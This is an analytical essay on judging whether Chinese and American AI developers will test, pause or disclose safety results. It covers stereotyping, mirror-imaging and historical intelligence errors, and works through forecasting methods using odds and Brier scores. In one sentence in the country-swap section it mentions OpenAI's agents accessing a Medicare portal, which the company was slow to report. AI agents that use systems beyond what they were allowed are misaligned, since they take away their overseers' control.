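The best-known test of such beliefs is *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues, 2005). The researchers asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to rate the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious to calm. They then compared the average ratings with results from standard personality questionnaires. In those, 25,732 people in 30 of the cultures had described themselves, and others had described 11,479 people they knew in 47 of the cultures.

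Across the traits, the median correlation between a culture's reputation and its measured personality was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The raters also exaggerated differences between cultures, putting the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points above the typical Indonesian on conscientiousness, whereas the largest measured gap between any two cultures was 8 points. For mainland China, the correlation between the believed and measured profiles was −0.02 on both kinds of questionnaire, though only 47 people supplied the believed profile.

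Even so, people within a culture agreed closely once the researchers averaged their answers, so agreement among analysts is poor evidence that they are right about a nation's character. Expertise may not help much either. Terracciano and colleagues cite an earlier study in which specialists in cross-cultural psychology did no better than chance at matching 26 cultures to their measured traits.

Critics replied that the questionnaires might be at fault. If Japanese people judge their own diligence against other Japanese, and Canadians against other Canadians, the averages could hide a real difference between the countries. McCrae, Chan and colleagues (2013), in *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes*, answered that if everyone did this, every country would score about average and different questionnaires could not show the same countries scoring high, as they tend to do. McCrae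 and colleagues admitted that their arguments were not definitive, then repeated the comparison with 3,323 new raters in 26 countries and again found only a weak relation. Beliefs about age and sex differences had proved quite accurate when measured with the same instrument, so it can detect a true stereotype.

Other work offers some support for national stereotypes. One study that McCrae and colleagues review found agreement in four of nine samples, including Russians describing Russians. But measured differences between countries seem to be small, so there is little real difference for a stereotype to describe. *Personality traits across countries* (Kajonius and Mac Giolla, 2017) surveyed 130,602 people in 22 countries and found more similarity than difference.

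All this research concerns the personalities of individuals, not governments. It gives a reason to distrust arguments that start from what "the Chinese" or "Americans" are like, but it can't show whether the Communist Party hides accidents or American companies skip tests. There are records that bear directly on both questions.

A stereotype can also reflect a real difference other than the one it describes. *National character stereotypes mirror language use* took the words and expressions most typical of Canadian and of American tweets and asked people to judge the personality of someone who used them. The personality differences they perceived between the two sets correlated at 0.85 with the national stereotypes. Similarly, an analyst who reads many Party documents or Silicon Valley manifestos may form a consistent picture of how people in a country write and mistake it for how they act.

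### Treating a country as one actor

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis observed that governments tend to see their rivals as more centralised and better coordinated than they are. Outsiders see the decision but not the quarrel before it, so they assume somebody planned the result.

Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a belief among many American policymakers that China is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Saying that "China wants AGI" treats Chinese companies, officials and researchers as if they all had the same aims and views. The chief executives of several Chinese companies do want to build AGI. But the government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention AGI, and officials have not pooled the country's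 computing power, as a state AGI project would require. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, doubts that larger language models will lead to it.

Chinese writers who explain American policy by hegemonism explain Nvidia and Anthropic the same way, although Nvidia calls chip export controls misguided and Anthropic wants them tighter.

Readers can usually detect the error of treating a country as a single actor by two signs: the country's name is the subject of a verb like "wants" or "fears", and the evidence comes from one organization while the prediction concerns another.

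### Character for the rival, circumstances for oneself

People tend to explain negative events by circumstances when they are involved themselves, and by character when other people are. Bertram Malle's *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006) pooled 173 studies and found this pattern for negative events but almost none overall. Psychologists had long taught that the pattern was general, because people know the pressures on themselves but often see only the conduct of others. AI forecasts are likely to show this bias when they concern accidents, concealment or racing, which are all negative events.

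In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a blog post that ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates. He said he keeps working on AI that may end his own career because other companies would build it anyway, so he has "no choice" but to join the arms race. He also wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He did not consider that Anthropic's staff might give the same reason for their own work.

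Americans, too, explain their own country's hurry by its circumstances and their rival's by its character. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, while advising the White House on AI, argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". On this view America hurries because it has to, whereas Drexel and Kelley attribute China's hurry to a recklessly ambitious government.

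An analyst can find the error by underlining the words that explain each side's conduct. If one side's conduct is explained with adjectives such as "reckless" or "arrogant" and the other's with phrases such as "had to" and "in response to", the analyst needs to explain both in the same way before comparing them.

### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a foreign decision-maker reasons as the analyst would. Analysts do this because they fill gaps in the evidence with the reasoning they know best. The belief that Beijing must be racing to AGI is partly this kind of error. Someone in Washington who thinks the first country to build AGI will dominate the world finds it hard to imagine a government that has heard the same argument and still spends its effort on putting AI into factories.

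Polls can also lead to mirror-imaging. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents, but fewer than 45 per cent of Americans, think AI does more good than harm. An American who gave that answer would probably be enthusiastic about AI, but a Chinese respondent may not be. In *Boarding China's Last Bus*, Zilan Qian (2026) thinks the mass layoffs of the 1990s taught many Chinese people that they could not stop an upheaval and could only adapt to it. Optimism and fear can therefore look the same from outside. This is an interpretation, but it explains how high approval can coexist with the fear for jobs that Sheehan reports. It also makes the poll weaker evidence of a careless attitude to risk.

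An analyst who predicts what foreign leaders will do without citing anything they wrote or said has probably assumed that those leaders reason as the analyst does. Phrases such as "any rational government would" are a common sign of this error.

### Borrowed analogies

An analyst who notices that a new rival resembles an old one in some respect may assume that the two are alike in others. The forum post *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* suggests that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner may have modelled China's aims on the Soviet Union's when he argued in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. The post admittedly relies on summaries of his essay and may be unfair to him, but the analogy is common. The investor Marc Andreessen called the release of DeepSeek's R1 model AI's Sputnik moment, although a private company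 built R1 and a state programme launched the Soviet satellite in 1957.

China, like the Soviet Union, has one ruling party that controls the news, so Chernobyl is a reasonable precedent for late public disclosure. The comparison is misleading in other ways, because Chinese AI companies publish their designs and compete for foreign customers, and Soviet weapons laboratories did neither. An analogy has been borrowed uncritically if the prediction comes from the old case and nobody has listed the differences. An analyst should name the shared feature that would cause the predicted conduct, and drop the analogy if there isn't one.

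### Treating secrecy and openness as the same evidence

The political scientist Ole Holsti studied how John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, interpreted Soviet conduct. In *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), he found that Dulles took hostile acts as proof of Soviet hostility and attributed friendly ones to weakness or trickery, so no Soviet act could have changed his mind.

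The Global Times editorial *Calling China-US AI competition ‘water-skiing’ is mere self-deception* objects to the same habit in AI. It complains that Chinese teams publish papers, weights and training methods, yet Western critics dismiss every advance as cheating. The complaint is partly fair, since an analyst who counts a closed Chinese model as concealment and an open one as a bid for foreign dependence will see bad intent whichever the developer chooses. But the same editorial interprets a Western comparison of China to a water-skier behind an American boat first as a sign of American anxiety and, a few paragraphs later, as a sign of American arrogance.

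Probability theory rules this out. If *H* is the hypothesis that a developer hides dangers, then

P(*H*) = P(open) × P(*H* | open) + P(secret) × P(*H* | secret)

An analyst's present estimate is a weighted average of the estimates they would hold after seeing each kind of conduct. If their suspicion of a rival starts at 60 per cent and would rise to 70 per cent on seeing secrecy, it has to fall below 60 per cent on seeing openness. It helps to ask any analyst what the rival could do next month that would lower their suspicion. If they can't name anything, their suspicion doesn't rest on the rival's conduct.

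### Team B and the danger of assuming difference

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts write a competing assessment of Soviet strategic forces from the evidence behind the official estimates. The panel on Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives: An Alternative View*, faulted the official analysts for mirror-imaging. It argued that they relied on "hard" data from satellites and other technical sources, interpreted them through American ideas about deterrence, and neglected "soft" evidence such as Soviet doctrine and history. It concluded that they had therefore missed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

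This was a reasonable criticism of method. Snyder made a similar one the following year, and Warner later confirmed that Soviet doctrine differed from American doctrine. Team B's own claims about weapons were much less accurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn's *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993). The team also suggested that the Soviet navy might already have some systems in service for detecting submarines without using sound, although it had found no evidence of any. Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on earlier estimates, concluded in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* (2003) that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate had proved wrong, and that the errors always exaggerated the threat.

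Team B saw that other analysts were assuming the Soviets were like Americans, but it then assumed they were different and used that assumption in place of missing evidence. Analysts of Chinese AI could easily make the same mistake. Chan fairly points out that American safety experts project their fears onto Beijing, but this doesn't show what Beijing does think.

### Soviet disbelief about biological weapons

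President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972. At about the same time it began a large secret expansion of its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme. They thought the Americans had just hidden their work better. Alibek says he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons programme. The Soviet staff's mistake was mirror-imaging. Their own programme used civilian institutes as cover, so they suspected that American institutes were doing the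 same.

Disbelief may not have been the main cause of the Soviet expansion. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how Soviet scientists also promoted the military uses of molecular biology to win support for their neglected field. American intelligence may have encouraged the disbelief. Garthoff argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of continuing American biological work.

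Americans made the same mistake in the opposite direction. Officials who thought germ weapons had little military value accepted a treaty without inspections, partly because they expected others to agree. Both governments wrongly assumed the other was like them, whereas Team B had wrongly assumed difference. An analyst can't decide in advance which assumption is right, and has to find out what the particular officials believe and are doing. The case also suggests that Beijing may not believe an American AI company has paused, even when it has.

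### American anxiety about China

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in ChinaTalk in December 2026 that American fear of China no longer reflects the evidence on capability. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones, yet people in Washington keep saying that China is catching up or may win. When she visited, several people told her that the United States needed a larger lead before it could slow down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how large. She fears that without a number, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation.

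She calls the supporting claims the "but China" bundle. Some are about inputs to AI, such as talent, electricity and data, and others are about its use, such as open models and their spread through the economy. In her view, people who make these claims mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and examples for the general pattern. For instance, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, but people who worry about talent point to prominent researchers who returned to China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips its developers lack.

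Qian's corrections are more convincing than her claim that anxiety drives people to selective evidence. Her figures on researchers can be checked, but that claim explains her opponents' views by their psychology, which is close to the error of explaining a rival's behavior by its character. Some of them may have a better reason than anxiety for wanting a larger lead, since nobody knows how much time safety work needs. Wang also treats China's electricity as a real advantage if its chip shortage ever ends, but Qian's argument is about the next few years, when she expects the shortage to continue.

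### Who gains from the race narrative

Anxiety helps keep the story of a race with China alive, but so does its political usefulness. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Transformer lists several groups that have used the story and gained, or stood to gain, from it:

- *Military suppliers.* Palantir and Scale AI warned of Chinese progress while urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale a deal worth $249 million in 2022.
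- *Opponents of regulation.* A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". A political fund launched by the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China.
- *AI developers.* OpenAI's submission to the White House on its AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of requests that included looser copyright rules on training data.
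- *Investors.* Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essay. It now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres.

Companies use the idea of an AI race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites the race as a reason to keep advanced chips from China, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Because each company can turn the idea to its own commercial advantage, the evidence for it deserves closer scrutiny.

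The story may still be true, since a supplier can profit from a real danger. Transformer has an interest too. It discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded some of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's chip controls. Its evidence is strongest on companies' public use of the narrative, which is on record, and weaker on what officials would have decided without it.

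### How a false forecast can come true

The sociologist Robert Merton described in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) how people who act on a false belief can make it true, as when depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

The same could happen with safety tests. Suppose an American regulator will drop a costly test if it thinks Chinese developers are more likely than not to skip theirs. The true chance is 30 per cent if Americans keep testing and 80 per cent if they stop. An analyst reasoning from Chinese culture puts it at 70 per cent. The regulator drops the test, and the Chinese developers, now under more pressure to keep up, probably drop theirs. The analyst then seems to have been right. The forecast was 40 percentage points too high when the regulator relied on it, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the Americans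 had kept testing.

Parts of this sequence have occurred. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. David Sacks defended the decision by pointing to DeepSeek's R1, and said the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". R1 came out on the day Trump revoked the order, so it was more likely a justification than a cause. According to Samm Sacks, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer said the new American plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

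One participant's complaint doesn't show that any Chinese developer tested less. American standards haven't simply fallen, either. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his objections were mainly to which models it covered, and the state later required large developers to publish safety frameworks. The sequence is therefore a plausible danger, but there is still little evidence for it.

A race with a rival doesn't have to lower safety standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* notes that American engineers developed the first formal risk analyses for nuclear systems during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had helped build the atomic bomb, proposed that the risk of death from nuclear power should not exceed the everyday risks people normally accept. His limit didn't depend on how safe Soviet reactors were. A regulator that sets standards this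 way can misjudge a rival's culture without weakening its own rules.

### The country-swap test

A quick way to find several of these errors is to replace the country's name, keep every other fact, and see whether the conclusion changes. It works best on a written forecast:

1. List the facts that the forecast relies on, including the relevant laws and institutions.
2. Replace the country and company names with those of the other country, or with neutral labels.
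3. Draw a conclusion from the new version, ideally by giving it to someone who hasn't seen the original.
4. If the conclusion has changed, find the fact that would justify the change and add it to both versions.
5. If there is no such fact, remove the part of the conclusion that depended on the name.

Analysts can check for stereotyping by asking whether they would explain the same conduct differently if the developer came from another country. OpenAI, for example, took at least ten days to report its agents' access to the Medicare portal. Many readers would attribute such a delay to lawyers and an unfinished investigation if the company were American, and to a culture of concealment if it were Chinese. A Chinese analyst can similarly imagine that DeepSeek leads the world and asks everyone to slow down. If that sounds responsible, the same request from Anthropic isn't by itself evidence of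 hegemonism.

Orchestras do something similar when they have candidates audition behind a screen. A writer for Sinica Podcast mentions these blind auditions when discussing the stereotype that East Asian musicians are technically competent but lack feeling, and compares that stereotype with the old image of Chinese engineers as copycats.

A test for stereotyping works better with separate groups, because people who know they are being tested can adjust their answers. Half the forecasters could read a case with the real country name, and the other half could read the same case with a neutral label. If the first half puts the chance of concealment at 70 per cent on average and the second at 50, the name accounts for about 20 points, apart from random differences between the groups.

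Those 20 points may reflect true information that forecasters associate with the name, rather than prejudice, even if nobody wrote that information down. For example, Chinese companies score lower in the Future of Life Institute's index. Forecasters who used such information should be able to say what it is and which act it helps predict.

### Keeping real differences in

Drexel and Kelley could fairly object that a test which treats all countries alike would hide what matters most about China, such as the censorship of news about accidents. An analyst who omits such facts for fear of stereotyping will make worse forecasts, and the omission does not help Chinese citizens, who are the first to suffer from a cover-up.

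The swap test keeps such facts if they appear in the first step. If a government can remove reports of accidents, the forecast of public disclosure should be lower, whatever the country. If the United States adopted such a power, the forecast for American companies should fall too. This is a claim about regime type, which an analyst can check and update. Censorship has much less bearing on whether engineers run a safety test. Chinese analysts should similarly keep American export controls and corporate lobbying in their account of the United States.

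A forecast can also include cultural differences if there is evidence for them. Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford, told Transformer that Americans tell a heroic story about achieving AGI that he doesn't find in most Chinese discussion. He is generalising about culture, but he limits the claim to "most" discussion, and a reader could test it by comparing what engineers in the two countries write.

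Liu's blog post shows how censorship affects such a comparison. He broke off a sentence about communism and living standards because he worried that censors would block it. But his attack on Anthropic was still online five days later, and state-owned media had covered it sympathetically. A sample of Chinese engineers' writing will therefore probably contain too much hostility to American companies and too little criticism of Chinese policy. A foreign analyst should allow for both before deciding what Chinese engineers believe.

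## Combining culture, incentives and observation into one forecast

An analyst who has good evidence of a cultural difference still has to decide how far it should move a forecast. A developer's past conduct already reflects its culture, its incentives and the rules it worked under, so it makes sense to start there and bring in culture late:

1. Fix the question.
2. Start from the developer's own record.
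3. Adjust for rules and incentives that have changed since.
4. Add culture only where it predicts something that the earlier steps don't.
5. Record who disagrees, and why.
6. Name the observations that would change the estimate.

Take an invented developer, which could be Chinese or American. Will it publish dangerous-capability results within 60 days of its next flagship release?

### The question and the record

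The analyst first has to define "publish dangerous-capability results". One workable definition requires the developer to release figures, in any language, from at least one test of its new flagship model for cyber, biological, chemical or loss-of-control capabilities. A summary without figures doesn't count, and neither do results from an outside laboratory. If the developer releases no flagship model by an agreed date, the question lapses.

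Suppose the developer published such results after one of its last six flagship releases. The simple share is one in six, or 17 per cent. But six releases is a short record, and with none in six the same method would put the chance at zero, which is far too confident. A standard correction, which goes back to the French mathematician Laplace, adds one imaginary publication and one imaginary failure to publish:

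(1 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 25%

This answer is right if the analyst thought every publication rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely before seeing the record. An analyst who knows that similar developers publish after about one release in five could instead add five imaginary releases, one with a publication and four without, which gives 2/11, or 18 per cent. That figure depends on which developers the analyst counts as similar.

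Starting from the record guards against the common mistake of neglecting base rates. Metaculus' *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* describes experiments in which people judged from a personal description whether someone was an engineer, and overlooked how many engineers were in the group. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* interviews a forecaster who had the top accuracy score from May to September and who starts with historical data. He is only one person, but his approach is consistent with the experiments.

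### What has changed since

The next steps are easier with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 25 per cent is odds of 1 to 3. For each new piece of evidence, the analyst multiplies the odds by how likely that evidence would be if publication were coming, divided by how likely it would be if not.

Suppose a new rule on reporting test results takes effect before the release. The analyst judges that such a rule would be in force before 60 per cent of releases that lead to publication and 20 per cent of those that don't. That ratio of three to one raises the odds of publication from 1/3 to 1, a probability of 50 per cent.

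The forecast makes the full adjustment for the rule because none of the six earlier releases took place under it. If the rule had applied to all six, no adjustment would be needed, since the record would already include its effect. However, if the rule only requires a confidential report to a regulator, the ratio is probably close to 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 3.

The analyst handles new incentives in the same way, such as when foreign customers start asking for test results or a close competitor starts publishing them. But these changes often happen together. If the government wrote the rule because foreign customers had complained, multiplying by separate ratios for the rule and the customers partly counts one cause twice.

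### What culture can add

A cultural adjustment needs evidence that the record and the rule don't already cover. The record can't show how managers will respond to a new rule. Suppose their recent articles and talks suggest that they read reporting duties narrowly and think published failures help foreign critics. The analyst judges this evidence 0.8 times as likely if publication is coming as if it isn't. The odds of publication fall from 1 to 0.8, so the forecast is 0.8/1.8, or 44 per cent.

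A colleague accepts the same record and the same ratio for the rule, but also multiplies by 0.3 for "a culture of secrecy". That gives odds of 0.3, or a forecast of 23 per cent. The forecast is now below the 25 per cent implied by the record alone, even though the only change since then is a rule that favours publication. The colleague has counted secrecy twice, because the evidence for a secretive culture is mostly that the developer published nothing after five of its six releases, and the 25 per cent already reflects that.

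The error is easier to see without the record. Someone who had never seen it might start at even odds, multiply by 0.3 for secrecy, and arrive at 23 per cent, almost the same as the forecast based on the record. Adding the rule would then raise the forecast to 47 per cent.

| Method | Starting odds | New rule | Culture | Final odds | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record, with a small cultural adjustment | 1/3 | × 3 | × 0.8 | 0.8 | 44% |
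| Record, with secrecy counted again | 1/3 | × 3 | × 0.3 | 0.3 | 23% |
| Culture in place of the record | 1 | × 3 | × 0.3 | 0.9 | 47% |

To check for double counting, an analyst can list the evidence behind the cultural ratio and cross out everything that the record or the rule already covers. If nothing is left, the ratio should be 1. A Chinese analyst who marks an American company down for "hegemonism" is double counting if the evidence of hegemonism is that company's past conduct. The country-swap test helps find ratios based only on a country's name.

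Strong new evidence, such as a leaked instruction not to publish, could justify a ratio of 0.3. But that would be evidence of a decision, and the analyst could use it without a theory of culture.

### Dissent and signs to watch for

If the two colleagues reported only the average of their forecasts, 34 per cent, a reader would not learn that they disagree about only one ratio. Their report should therefore give both forecasts and explain why they differ. Perry World House (2022), a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed many current and former American national security officials about forecasting. It recommended using explicit percentages and providing context for any forecast that combines several people's estimates.

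Forecasters also have a practical reason to keep the minority view. In *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary*, Davis (2016) notes that best estimates of how an adversary thinks have often been wrong, and that keeping alternative models encourages governments to hedge. A regulator who knows that one competent analyst puts the chance at 23 per cent may arrange another way to get the results.

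The last step is to write down, before anything happens, which observations would move the forecast and by how much. For the 44 per cent forecast they might be:

- *The regulator allows confidential filing.* The ratio for the rule drops from 3 to 1, and the forecast falls to 21 per cent.
- *The developer publishes similar results for a smaller model.* If this is four times as likely when publication of the flagship's results is coming, the forecast rises to 76 per cent.
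- *Thirty days pass after the release without results.* If three-quarters of developers that publish within 60 days do so in the first 30, the forecast falls to 17 per cent.

These sizes are judgements, but they help an analyst decide what to research first. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, which sets out a five-step procedure from RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus, gives priority to factors that are both important and uncertain. Here that means the wording of the rule, which can move the forecast by 23 points. Removing the cultural adjustment would move it by only 6, so an analyst with limited time should start by reading the rule.

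### Scoring the two forecasts

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. If *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(*f* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Developer publishes | Developer doesn't publish |
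|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 23% | 0.59 | 0.05 |

If the developer publishes nothing, the 23 per cent forecast, which counted secrecy twice, scores better than the 44 per cent forecast. That doesn't vindicate it, because the 44 per cent forecast also made non-publication the more likely outcome. If 44 per cent is exactly right, the 23 per cent forecast would have the worse average score over a long run of such cases, 0.29 against 0.25, but it would score better in 56 per cent of them. It would still have the better average over ten independent questions of this kind about 28 per cent of the time, and over a hundred about 1 per cent of the time.

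Each frontier developer releases too few flagship models to compare forecasts reliably, so analysts have to pool forecasts across developers and acts. The pooled questions aren't fully independent, because one new law or accident can change several answers at once. This makes a reliable comparison take even longer. A similar dispute arose over whether an American prediction market had forecast better than ordinary intelligence reports. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the evidence, argues that it doesn't yet settle the question.

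Intelligence agencies judge analysis by whether it was accurate, whether it met professional standards, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle (2025) compares these three tests in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* and finds them all imperfect. Of the last two, the professional standards test is more useful for a single forecast about a single release, because a reviewer can find double counting in the written steps without waiting for an outcome.

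### Key assumptions check

Intelligence agencies teach structured methods meant to catch such errors. In a *key assumptions check*, analysts list what they are taking for granted and question each item. In the example, they would notice that they assume the rule will take effect on time, the next flagship will resemble the last six, and outsiders will be able to find any published results. They would also have to state the assumptions behind the 0.3 for secrecy.

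Combining culture, incentives and observation into one forecast is sensible and takes little effort, but there is hardly any evidence that it improves accuracy. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found little or no evidence on whether particular techniques correct the errors they target. In their pilot study of a small set of intelligence publications, those that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes. That is a benefit, but an analyst can consider many outcomes and still give them the wrong probabilities.

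### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to reduce confirmation bias. The analyst gives each plausible hypothesis a column and each piece of evidence a row, then marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis. After dropping the evidence that fits every hypothesis, the analyst prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

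If a developer has published nothing about its tests, an analyst using the grid would set that fact aside, because it fits every explanation (the developer ran no tests, kept the results private, or reported them only to the state). The analyst would then have to look for evidence that distinguishes between these explanations.

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, randomly assigning half to a half-day of training in it and leaving the other half to work as they liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population, and the analysts had 12 clues about the man, such as his language, and the share of each tribe that matched each clue. The best answer was the tribe with 30 per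 cent of the population, which had a 46 per cent chance of being his if the clues were independent.

| Result | Trained in the method | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered which clues separated the hypotheses | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

The trained analysts thought harder about which clues mattered, but most of them ignored how common each tribe was. They were also more likely than the others to reach conclusions that didn't follow from their own reasoning. In the publishing example, the same mistake would be to ignore that the developer had published after only one release in six.

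The experiment was small, most of the analysts were fairly new to the job, and the puzzle included reliable numbers of a kind nobody has for a foreign AI company. The difference between 9 and 8 correct answers is too small to favour either group. Earlier results are mixed. Artner and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment, the grid reduced confirmation bias only in people without a professional background in intelligence.

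The method therefore looks useful for deciding what evidence to seek but poor for estimating probabilities. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) similarly proposes supplementing the older techniques with probability estimates and carefully framed questions. An analyst could use the grid to choose the evidence for steps three and four, then use odds to combine it.

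### Reasoning from the adversary's position

*Role Thinking* reports a direct test of the common advice that analysts should put themselves in the other side's shoes. Participants read about nine real conflicts, thought about how each party would see the situation, and predicted what it would decide. The 27 naval postgraduates, whom the researchers treated as experts, were right 31 per cent of the time and the 103 second-year students 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing.

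Groups of students who took the parties' roles in the same conflicts and dealt with one another did much better. Their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time. Green got a similar result with eight conflicts in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*. Game theorists were right in 31 per cent of 102 forecasts, students using their own judgement in 32 per cent of 357, and role-playing groups in 62 per cent of 105. A likely reason is that a decision in a conflict depends on how several parties respond to one another, which is hard for one person to work out.

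Other research counts against the advice. *A matter of perspective*, an article from the accountancy body ACCA, describes 25 experiments in which 2,816 Americans and Israelis predicted other people's thoughts, feelings and preferences. Imagining the other person's view never made them more accurate, and seemed to make them less so. Reasoning carefully from a wrong idea of someone makes the error worse, and an American who imagines being a Chinese executive starts from an American's idea of Chinese executives.

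An agency that wants to forecast publication could therefore ask small groups to play the developer's safety team, sales managers and regulator, and see what they decide. There are good reasons not to rely on role-playing alone. Green and his colleague Scott Armstrong produced all the role-playing results, none of them concerns AI safety, and even the best groups were wrong about four times in ten. Players in Washington may also bargain like Americans whatever roles they are given.

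### Experts with one large idea

Strategic culture is attractive partly because one idea seems to explain so much. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over roughly two decades. He compared *hedgehogs*, who explain most events by one big idea, with *foxes*, who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily, using terms borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. The foxes were more accurate. The hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, where they knew enough to explain away facts that didn't fit. Simple rules that extrapolated from past cases beat both groups.

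Tetlock didn't assign anyone a style of thinking, so foxes may have done better for other reasons. Hedgehogs are also sometimes right about a dramatic change that everyone else misses. But Tetlock's result supports starting a forecast from the record and using culture as one factor among several. It also counts against trusting a specialist on China or America who explains every company by the same national trait.

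In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) compared 106 forecasts from experts with 169 from novices about eight real conflicts. The experts' unaided forecasts were little better than the novices'.

Developing detailed scenarios can also make predictions less accurate. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments in Tetlock's book in which this happened. Defenders of scenarios reply that intelligence agencies use them to show what might happen, not to predict it. An analyst who has just written a vivid scenario about a Chinese cover-up should probably wait before estimating its probability.

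### How much observation would add

These methods, including grids and role-play, only reorganise what an analyst already knows, so they cannot reveal a test result on a company's server. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of structured techniques, acknowledges that foreign actors' intentions and capabilities are especially hard to understand when they are concealed.

The Brier score gives a rough comparison. Suppose again that the true chance of publication is 44 per cent. Correcting the double counting would lower the expected score from 0.29 to 0.25. If the analyst also had a source inside the company who was right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the company will publish, the expected score would fall further to 0.09, a gain more than three times as large. But correcting the reasoning takes almost no effort, and such a source may be impossible to find. Four kinds of observation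 are more realistic, and they differ in what they can verify.

| Observation | Testing | Pause | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | What the model can do and what it refuses, but not which tests the developer ran | Only whether a release has happened | Whether the developer's published claims about the model are accurate |
| Outside evaluators in the company | Which tests the developer ran, and the results | Whether training stopped, if they can see the computing records | Whether the developer left out important results, if they may say so |
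| Incident notification | Very little, unless the report explains how the developer found the fault | Very little, unless the report names a system that the developer shut down | That the developer reported this incident, and how quickly |
| Expert dialogues | Nothing directly, though participants may describe normal practice | Nothing directly, though they may agree on what would count | Nothing directly, though they may agree on what to report |

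*Tests of released models* need the least cooperation. Remler wants the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. When he wrote in June 2026, the department had published only three assessments, each weeks or months after release, and had delayed them even after finishing the technical work. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 appeared a week after that model's release in July, which shows that publication can be much faster. Three days is enough for a standard set of tests but probably too short to find a capability that appears only with unusual prompting, so the department should label a quick assessment preliminary and follow it with a longer one.

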